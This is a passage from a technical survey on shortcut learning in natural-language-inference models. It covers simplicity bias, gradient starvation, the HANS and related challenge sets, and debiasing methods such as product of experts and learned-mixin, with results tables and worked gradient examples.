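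Shah and colleagues prove that a network can learn a simple feature and almost completely ignore a more complex one that predicts the label just as well. In the data for their theorem, two inputs each predict the label perfectly, one with a single threshold and the other with two, and the remaining inputs are noise. After training, the network makes almost no errors on new data. Its weights on the simple input are larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs, and the weights on the complex input have barely moved from their random starting values.

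The theorem holds for a network with one hidden layer, a particular random starting point and a training set within a certain range of sizes. It also assumes the hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. The hinge loss is exactly zero once the network gets an example right by a set margin. None of these conditions describes BERT, which has many layers and starts from pre-trained weights.

Experiments suggest that the effect is more general. In one, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their answers. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles, so it could tell them apart.

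Another experiment comes closer to an annotation artifact, because the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

The networks in that experiment also got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their *training* examples right, including most of those where the simple feature was misleading. They apparently memorized these examples, since they had not learned the features that explain them. Memorizing them would remove the only pressure away from the shortcut, which is one explanation for why a shortcut can last.

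Applying these results to language means assuming that accidental cues are simpler than the task, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. The assumption is plausible for "not", a single word, but less obvious for a cue such as writing style. It is also unclear how to count cuts for a sentence. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial data because a feature had no general definition. They supply one and establish simplicity bias under it, again for networks with one hidden layer.

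### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias affects which feature a network learns, and learning one feature can keep the network from learning another, as in the 100 examples above. This second effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper considers a class where every example has one feature and only some have a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one already accounts for most of the label.

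*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a formal definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. In symbols,

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

where *s*₁ is the strength of feature 1 and *z*₂ is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are coupled, meaning roughly that they occur in the same examples.

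The proof covers two labels, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. The features are mathematical directions computed from the network and the data, with no guarantee that one corresponds to the word "not" and another to contradiction.

A small experiment shows the effect using points in a plane that belong to two curved, interlocking groups. A network with 500 hidden units normally learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. If the groups are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line can just separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate is still informative, but the loss is already close to zero without it. Training for longer didn't bring the curved boundary back, and neither did several standard ways of preventing overfitting. Penalizing large logits did bring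 it back, which fits the explanation, because the penalty keeps the logits from growing so large that the gradient vanishes.

Starvation isn't always harmful. If the test data share the dominant feature, as in-distribution data usually do, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set built to test whether NLI models had learned shortcuts. It targets three rules that predict entailment from the words the premise and hypothesis share. The table gives an example that each rule gets wrong and the accuracy of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI.

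| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT, entailed examples | BERT, non-entailed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
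| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

Learning these rules helps a model fit MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is therefore right 89% of the time, about as often as the cue in the 100 examples above. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first, so they are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they seem.

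HANS has ten templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any order. This avoids absurd hypotheses, such as a book reading a student, which a model could reject for their absurdity alone. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counted an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

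BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, which gave it an average of about 55% over the six groups. Guessing would give a similar average, but with about 50% in every group. The same model scored 84% on MNLI. Three older models did even worse than BERT, scoring no more than 11% on any group of non-entailed examples.

Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, although the sentences are harder than MNLI's. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with nearly the same accuracy on entailed examples (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT also seems to have the necessary grammar. It does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require finding the subject, yet it scored 0% on the examples that swap the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI gave BERT little evidence that this knowledge matters for inference.

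McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI's 392,702. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Since BERT might have memorized the templates, they repeated the experiment several times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those. Accuracy on examples where subject and object trade places rose from 0% to 100%, even though BERT had seen no such examples in training.

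On other templates, accuracy fell. Without the new data, BERT correctly labelled 100% of entailed examples with a passive premise, but this dropped to 0% when the new data included passive premises only in non-entailed examples. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. On an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, training with the full set of new examples raised accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

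### Other challenge sets

Research on debiasing often uses four other test sets. The hard subsets that Gururangan and colleagues made from SNLI and MNLI have the advantage of using sentences that people wrote. On MNLI's matched test set, the DIIN model scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

FEVER-Symmetric tests fact verification, where a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT could correctly label 61.7% of the claims in the FEVER dataset without seeing any evidence, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Phrases like "did not" were strongly associated with refuted claims. To remove such cues, they wrote a new claim and new evidence to match each original pair. For example, one original pair has a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and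 evidence that he is, and the new pair says he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Swapping the evidence between these two pairs gives two more, both refuted. Each claim then appears once as supported and once as refuted, so the claim alone doesn't predict the label. The set has 956 pairs. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

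*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests paraphrase detection on pairs made by swapping words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The usual training data for this task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contain only about 1,000 pairs with identical words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Calling every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85%.

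In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence says that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean. In the worst case, where the procedure tried several sentences and kept the one that hurt each model most, the average F1 score across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. With one sentence picked at random, the scores of the four main models fell less, to between 39% and 47%, and people's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

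Here too, training on a challenge set's examples can create a new cue. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence of every paragraph. To prevent this, the paper varies the false answers and the position of the misleading sentence.

### The same training, a hundred times

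A single HANS score is weak evidence about a training method, because it depends heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the output layer, a tiny part of the network.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
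| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS non-entailed, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailed, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object trade places (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The original HANS study tested a single BERT model. Its 16% on lexical overlap was one standard deviation (12 points) below the mean of the 100 runs, and its 0% on swapped subjects and objects was as low as any of them. The difference in lexical overlap scores between two BERT models trained in the same way would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that to between 7 and 8 points, so a moderate gain on lexical overlap could still be luck.

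The runs all have nearly the same MNLI scores, so those scores can't identify the better runs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many parameter settings fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run ends up with. A follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

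### Why pre-training helps

HANS scores also depend on the pre-trained model and on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models for up to 20 passes through the data and averaged five runs of each. They trained on MNLI to test on HANS, and on QQP to test on PAWS.

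| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Tu and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model does better on HANS because it learns more from the few counterexamples in MNLI, rather than because it has already learned the relevant grammar from other text. They count 727 non-entailed examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The HANS study counted 261, but even 727 is under 0.2% of the training data.

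To test their explanation, they removed non-entailed examples from MNLI, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Most of these models therefore still needed counterexamples, though pre-training helped them learn more from a small number.

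The same explanation accounts for the poor results on PAWS. QQP contains only 247 counterexamples of the relevant kind, and PAWS needs more of them because its sentences are longer and more varied. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. A high HANS score therefore partly reflects how easy its templates are to learn.

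Longer fine-tuning helped because, as the 100 examples suggest, the counterexamples keep changing the model after the other examples have stopped. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. In an earlier result with less fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS, almost 9 points lower, a difference as large as the gains many debiasing methods report. The amount of fine-tuning also affects comparisons between models. Du and colleagues cite an advantage of around 20% for RoBERTa-base over BERT-base, which matches the gap between RoBERTa-base's 74.1% and BERT-base's older 53.8%, but the gap is 12 points when both models get the same fine-tuning.

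## Training against a biased model with product of experts and learned-mixin

Product of experts and learned-mixin both involve two stages of training. Clark and colleagues first train the bias model on the cue alone and freeze its parameters. They then train the main model on a loss computed from the two models' combined prediction, and use only the main model at test time.

The bias model can be any classifier that does well on the training data and is likely to do badly on examples where the cue fails. But it must not memorize its training examples, because the main model trains on the same ones. If the bias model were confident and right on all of them, the main model would have nothing left to learn.

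### The combined prediction

Let *b* be the bias model's class probabilities for an example and *p* the main model's. The combined prediction is

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and dividing by the sum of these products over all labels. The loss is the cross-entropy of *p̂*, and training updates only the main model's parameters.

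Suppose a hypothesis contains "not" and the bias model gives *b* = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for contradiction, neutral and entailment. At the start of training, the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3, so the combined distribution *p̂* equals *b*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's logit for the correct label is the combined probability of that label minus 1.

| Training | Correct label | Its combined probability | Gradient on its logit |
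|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Product of experts | Contradiction (the cue is right) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Product of experts | Neutral (the cue is wrong) | 0.05 | −0.95 |

The counterexample's gradient is 9.5 times as large as that of the example that agrees with the cue. In ordinary training, the two gradients start out equal. If the hypothesis has no cue and the bias model gives each label a probability of one third, the gradient is −0.67, as in ordinary training.

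The same arithmetic applies to the earlier case of two labels, with 90 examples that agree with a cue and 10 counterexamples. If the bias model gives 0.9 to the cued label, each of the 90 examples pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each counterexample with 0.9. The total push is 9 − 9 = 0 towards the cue and 9 + 9 = 18 towards the task feature. Product of experts starts in this state, which ordinary training reaches only after the model has learned the cue. But 18 is much less than the initial push of 50 in ordinary training, so learning is slower. He and colleagues noticed this and trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four.

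The push towards the cue starts at zero but changes as the main model learns the task feature. Suppose the main model has learned enough to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on its own. The combined probability of the correct label is then 0.99 on the 90 agreeing examples and 0.5 on the 10 counterexamples. The agreeing examples push towards the cue with a total strength of 1.1, and the counterexamples push away from it with a strength of 5. Because the main model never learned the cue, this net push away from it can teach the model the reverse of the shortcut, that "not" is a sign against contradiction.

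He and colleagues, who call their version DRiFt, add the two models' logits, which gives the same *p̂*. They rewrite the loss to show how it differs from ordinary cross-entropy. For a correct label *y*,

−log *p̂*_y = −log *p*_y − log *b*_y + log Σ_k *p*_k *b*_k

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a constant because the bias model is frozen. The last term is smallest when the two models put their probability on different labels, so minimizing it pushes the main model's predictions away from the bias model's.

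These methods depend on counterexamples, which are training examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. He et al. planted a cue in SNLI by writing the name of a label and "and" before each hypothesis. In the training data the name was correct at a chosen rate and random otherwise, and in the test data it was always random. Their bias model received the whole hypothesis, as if they knew only roughly where the cue was. At a rate of 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of test accuracy, and DRiFt lost at most about 5. At 100%, every model scored at chance on the test set. With no counterexamples, the bias model was right on every training example, so the main model's gradient was zero.

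### Why multiplying the predictions makes sense

Clark and colleagues derive the product from an assumption about the data. Here *x*ᵇ is the cue, *x*⁻ᵇ is everything else in the example and *c* is the label. They aim to model *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ), the probability of the label given everything except the cue.

1. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*c* | *x*) is proportional to *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ) · *p*(*x*ᵇ | *c*, *x*⁻ᵇ).
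2. Assume that the cue and the remaining evidence are independent given the label. The second factor is then just *p*(*x*ᵇ | *c*).
3. By Bayes' rule again, *p*(*x*ᵇ | *c*) is proportional to *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ) / *p*(*c*).

Together these give

*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ) · *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ) / *p*(*c*)

The first factor can't be trained directly, because it is usually impossible to remove the cue from a sentence and keep everything else. The bias model supplies *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ), so if the product has to match *p*(*c* | *x*), the main model has to learn the part that doesn't involve the cue.

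The class prior *p*(*c*) is the frequency of each label. Both factors already include it, so the formula divides by it once to avoid counting it twice. Clark and colleagues leave the division out. This makes no difference on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. On a dataset where 80% of the examples were contradictions, the main model would have to learn to compensate for the missing division. Given an example with no evidence either way, it would assign equal probabilities to all labels instead of 80% to contradiction.

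The derivation also assumes that the bias model's probabilities are accurate. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen et al., 2021) shows that the best main model for a given *b* is proportional to P(*Y* | *X*) / *b*. Suppose there are two labels, and contradiction has a true probability of 0.8 given the whole example, but an overconfident bias model gives it 0.9. The main model then scores contradiction at 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and the other label at 0.2/0.1 = 2, so it predicts the wrong label. If the bias model had given contradiction 0.7, the scores would have been 1.14 and 0.67, and the main model would have predicted contradiction correctly.

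Xiong and colleagues found that the usual bias models for MNLI and for the fact-verification dataset FEVER gave inaccurate probabilities. They corrected these with a small extra model before training the main one. Averaged over five runs, the accuracy of product of experts rose from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on MNLI. The HANS gain is smaller than the uncorrected runs' standard deviation of 3.4 points. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric was clearer, from 62.0% to 65.9%, with standard deviations of just over one point.

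### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption fails if something else in the example indicates how reliable the cue is. Negation might, for instance, predict contradiction better in short hypotheses than in long ones. Learned-mixin therefore gives the bias model a weight that depends on the example:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*), with *g*(*x*) = softplus(*w* · *h*)

Here *h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the example, *w* is a vector learned along with the other parameters, and softplus(*z*) = log(1 + *e*^*z*). Softplus is always positive, which prevents the main model from reversing the bias model's prediction. The table uses the same *b* = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the same main model, which gives each label a probability of 1/3.

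| *g* | Combined prediction | Gradient if the cue is right | Gradient if the cue is wrong | Entropy of softmax(*g* log *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.10 |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.10 | −0.95 | 0.39 |
| 2 | (0.994, 0.003, 0.003) | −0.006 | −0.997 | 0.04 |

At *g* = 0 the bias model has no effect and training is ordinary. At *g* = 1 the method is product of experts, and at *g* = 2 it treats the cue as more reliable than the bias model's probabilities imply.

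The method's weakness is that *g* can collapse to zero on all examples. The combined prediction is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) whether the main model ignores the cue and *g* = 1 or the main model has learned the cue and *g* = 0. The loss is therefore identical and does not favor the model without the shortcut.

Learned-mixin+H breaks this tie by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a chosen constant times the entropy in the last column. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the labels. It is highest at *g* = 0, so the penalty discourages ignoring the bias model. Clark and colleagues selected constants from 0.005 to 2 on their test sets. The guarantee that Xiong and colleagues proved for product of experts does not hold for learned-mixin, because *g* changes what the main model has to learn.

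### Three planted cues

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on MNLI with cues they had planted, so they knew exactly what the bias model should capture. They put a 0, 1 or 2 before each hypothesis, one number for each label, and gave the bias model only that number. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM. They built three versions of the training data.

- In Indicator, the number matches the correct label 80% of the time.
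- In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one label.
- In Dependent, a second number at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the cue is reliable. In 80% of examples the end number is 0 and the cue is right 90% of the time. In the rest it is 1 and the cue is random.

Each cell below gives accuracy on test data where the cue is random, then on test data where the cue behaves as in training. A model that ignored the cue would have the same accuracy on both.

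| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% / 86.5% | 68.1% / 83.6% | 63.2% / 87.9% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% / 82.7% | 70.4% / 83.3% | 69.8% / 85.5% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% / 81.3% | 77.3% / 80.4% | 71.9% / 85.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% / 81.4% | 77.8% / 78.9% | 75.8% / 77.7% |
| Learned-mixin+H | 76.8% / 77.7% | 77.9% / 78.6% | 75.8% / 76.7% |
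| Trained with a random cue | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% |

Reweighting, a simpler alternative, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. It works fairly well on Indicator. The bias model gives about 0.8 to the label the number points to, so examples where that label is correct get a weight of 0.2 and counterexamples get 0.9. The examples that agree with the number then make up 47% of the total weight instead of 80%, which is closer to the 33% expected from a random cue.

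On Excluder, reweighting barely changes the data. The bias model gives 0.03 to the label it rules out and 0.485 to each of the others. The correct label is one of those two in 97% of the examples, so these all get the same weight, about 0.5. Reweighting raises the share of examples where the number matches the label only from 3% to 5.5%. Product of experts succeeds here because it works on each label separately. The combined prediction already gives the excluded label only 0.03, so the main model gains little by learning to exclude it.

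Product of experts has the most trouble with Dependent. The bias model doesn't receive the end number, so it gives the cued label a probability of about 0.79 on every example, which is the cue's average reliability. That is far too high when the end number is 1. The main model does receive the end number, so it can correct the combined prediction by lowering its own probability for the cued label. With no other evidence, it would have to lower that probability to 6% to cancel the bias model completely. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% on these examples, where an unbiased model would average about 33%. The main model still makes this correction at test time, when the bias model is no longer used.

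Learned-mixin averaged 34.5% on the same examples. Its *g* was 0.00 when the end number was 1 and averaged 1.91 otherwise, so it had learned when to switch the bias model off. The penalty added almost nothing on Dependent because *g* had not collapsed. The penalty mattered more on Indicator than one would guess from the first accuracy figure. With product of experts or plain learned-mixin, the main model still used the cue, scoring five points higher when it was intact than when it was random. With the penalty, the difference was under one point.

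### Results on HANS

The methods ranked differently on natural cues. For HANS, the challenge set on word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear bias model with features such as whether every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise. They trained BERT-base on MNLI eight times with each method. In the table below, the two middle columns show averages over the three overlap rules.

| Method | HANS | Entailed examples | Non-entailed examples | MNLI |
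|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin+H | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 84.0% |

Product of experts gained 45 points on non-entailed examples and lost 34 on entailed ones. Much of the change therefore comes from the model answering "not entailed" more often, which helps on one half of HANS and hurts on the other. On the lexical overlap rule, accuracy rose from 49% to 81% on non-entailed examples but fell from 96% to 54% on entailed ones, so the average dropped by about five points. This looks like the over-correction in the planted-cue test, with the model now treating high overlap as evidence against entailment. The net improvement came from the subsequence and constituent rules.

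Learned-mixin avoided that loss but gained little. Reweighting, the weakest debiasing method on the planted cues, did best overall. Clark and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs and suggested that the more complex methods may have worsened BERT's instability.

He and colleagues compared bias models instead of ways of combining them. They report F1 scores for BERT on the non-entailed class of HANS.

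| Bias model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5% |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3% |
| Words of both sentences, without their order | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1% |
| Hand-made features, including overlap | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7% |

Scores on entailed examples rose too, so the improvement is more than a shift towards answering "not entailed". The hand-made features helped most on two of the three rules, as expected from a bias model designed around overlap. But the largest gain on lexical overlap came from the hypothesis-only model, which has no information about overlap. Some of that gain probably comes from longer training, since the debiased models had eight passes through the data and the ordinary ones had four. Tu and colleagues found that more passes raise HANS scores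 even without debiasing. Scores on lexical overlap also vary the most between runs.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) did not find this transfer in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. With a hypothesis-only bias model, their BERT improved from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard part of MNLI, but it scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% of ordinary training. A bias model built on overlap raised HANS to 66.3%. They also multiplied in both bias models at once, so the combined prediction was softmax(log *p* + log *b*₁ + log *b*₂), and BERT scored 78.6% on the hard part of MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. Product of experts seems to protect mainly against the cues in the bias model, and it can handle several if someone describes each one.

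A stronger bias model also reduces accuracy more on ordinary data, because it already captures more of what the main model could have learned. With the hand-made features, BERT lost 2.8 points on MNLI, while Decomposable Attention, an older model, lost 13.4 points, from 72.2% to 58.8%. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so a bias model based on shared words leaves it little to learn.

The hand-made features also include whether the hypothesis contains "not" or "n't", but debiasing with them did little to reduce the negation shortcut. He and colleagues tested this on MNLI examples with added phrases like "false is not true", which don't change the label. BERT's F1 on entailed examples was 2.4 after ordinary training and 4.3 after debiasing with the hand-made features. The best bias model, which used unordered words, raised it to 17.9. They point out that the added phrases also make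 the input unusual in other ways, which debiasing against a cue wouldn't fix.

### How well the HANS gains repeat

Several groups have since rerun product of experts on HANS. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, used the code of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and averaged six runs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, compared their own method with product of experts. All results in the table are for BERT.

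| Study | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 63.8% |

Every study finds a gain, ranging from less than one point to more than eleven. The largest gain, from Ravuru and Srivastava, depends on a weak baseline, and their debiased model ends up little better than the models Clark and colleagues trained without debiasing. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports the highest figure, 69.8% for product of experts with a known-bias model, but only 38.7% on the worst group of HANS examples.

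Xiong and colleagues also give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. They list DRiFt and product of experts separately, although the two formulas are equivalent, and used the same bias model for both. The five-run averages on HANS still differed, at 66.5% and 68.1%.

The evidence from fact verification is more consistent. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias model that received only the claim, and raised BERT's score on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%. Modarressi and colleagues ran the same code and got 64.3%, against a baseline of 56.5%. The cue is also easier to isolate in this task because it lies entirely in the claim.

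Modarressi and colleagues object that product of experts reduces the main model's learning from any example the bias model gets right, even if the main model would have reached the answer by other means. They estimate how much each word contributes to each model's prediction. They use the product-of-experts loss when the two models depend on similar words, and move towards ordinary cross-entropy when the words differ. This gave 67.0% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 65.2% for a fixed mixture of the two losses. The standard deviations were about two points, so the benefit of comparing words is uncertain.

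### Question answering

The entropy penalty made the most difference on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each paragraph. The question-answering model picks the first and last words of the answer from the paragraph. Clark and colleagues treat each choice as a classification with one class per word and apply the same formulas to both.

The bias model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. A "filtered" version leaves out numbers and pronouns because the misleading sentences never repeat the ones in the question. That choice uses knowledge of how the test set was built. The main model is an updated version of BiDAF, a recurrent network, and performance is measured in F1.

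| Method | Worst of several added sentences | One random added sentence | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting, filtered | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts, filtered | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin, filtered | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned-mixin+H, filtered | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |
| Learned-mixin+H, unfiltered | 48.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |

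Plain learned-mixin had no effect because *g* had fallen to an average of 0.13. With the penalty, the average was 5.16. Such a high value is plausible because the bias model gives every word in a sentence the same score, which spreads its probability over many words. The 9.3-point gain in the first column came with a 4.7-point drop on ordinary SQuAD. Without the filter, the gain was 5.8 points and the drop was 6.5, so more than a third of the improvement depended on knowing how the misleading sentences were made.

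The same collapse occurred on a second question-answering test. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about locations from the training data of the trivia dataset TriviaQA and tested only on location questions. The shortcut here is to prefer the kinds of names that were answers in training. Ordinary training and learned-mixin both got 41.2% of the answers exactly right, product of experts got 44.4% and learned-mixin+H got 47.8%. The average *g* was 0.25 without the penalty and 5.01 with it. Learned-mixin+H has the best results on both tests, but its penalty was tuned on the test data.

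### A recent result on SNLI

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports debiasing with almost no loss of accuracy. The study trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter network, on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model. Accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training. The main model and the bias model gave the same answer on 45.0% of test examples, down from 49.85%.

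The training scheme weights each example by about 1 / *confidence*^1.5, where *confidence* is the bias model's highest probability for any label, right or wrong. It never multiplies two predictions, so it isn't product of experts, despite the title. If the bias model predicts *b* = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the weight is 1.17 whether the cue is right or not. If it gives each label a third, the weight is 5.2. The scheme therefore plays down counterexamples as much as examples that agree with the cue, while product of experts makes counterexamples count for more.

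The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret because the bias model's accuracy is unclear: Mathew's results table gives 45.8%, but the text gives 57.7%. A perfect classifier would agree with the bias model as often as the bias model is right. If the bias model's accuracy is 45.8%, a classifier with 89.3% accuracy, whose successes and mistakes were unrelated to the bias model's, would agree with it about 44% of the time. The ordinarily trained model is about six points above that level and the reweighted model about one, which would be a substantial reduction. If the accuracy is 57.7%, the expected agreement is about 54%, and both models are below it, so debiasing had no excess agreement to remove.

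A bias model with 45.8% accuracy captures only some of SNLI's cues. Always choosing the most common label gives about 34%, and the fastText classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% from the hypothesis alone. Lower agreement with the bias model therefore doesn't rule out reliance on the cues it missed. The accuracy of 89.1% doesn't rule it out either, because SNLI's test set contains the same cues as its training set. The closest thing to a challenge set is a group of 150 SNLI test examples with a negation word and high overlap. The reweighted model scored 82.7% on these and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six examples.

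## Weak models that find the bias on their own

Product of experts requires a bias model, and so far every bias model came from someone who already knew where to look for the cue. In 2020, Sanh and colleagues and Utama and colleagues independently removed the need for this knowledge. They kept the training scheme but assumed that whatever a deliberately weakened model learns first is probably a cue.

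This works only if cues are easier to learn than the task and the handicap stops the model before it learns much of the task. The planted number codes support the first condition, at least for a very easy cue. The second depends on the handicap. Sanh and colleagues limited the model's size, and Utama and colleagues limited the number of training examples.

### A bias model with 4 million parameters

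Sanh and colleagues first fine-tune TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with 4 million parameters, on the whole training set with ordinary cross-entropy. They then freeze it and use it as the bias model while training BERT-base on the same examples with product of experts.

TinyBERT alone scores 66.9% on MNLI, against 84.5% for BERT-base. On HANS it gets 99.8% of the entailed examples right but only 0.4% of the non-entailed ones, so it almost always follows the word-overlap rule, though nobody built it to capture overlap.

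To find out what else TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues took the 1,000 training examples it got wrong most confidently and sorted them by hand. The percentages below are shares of all 1,000.

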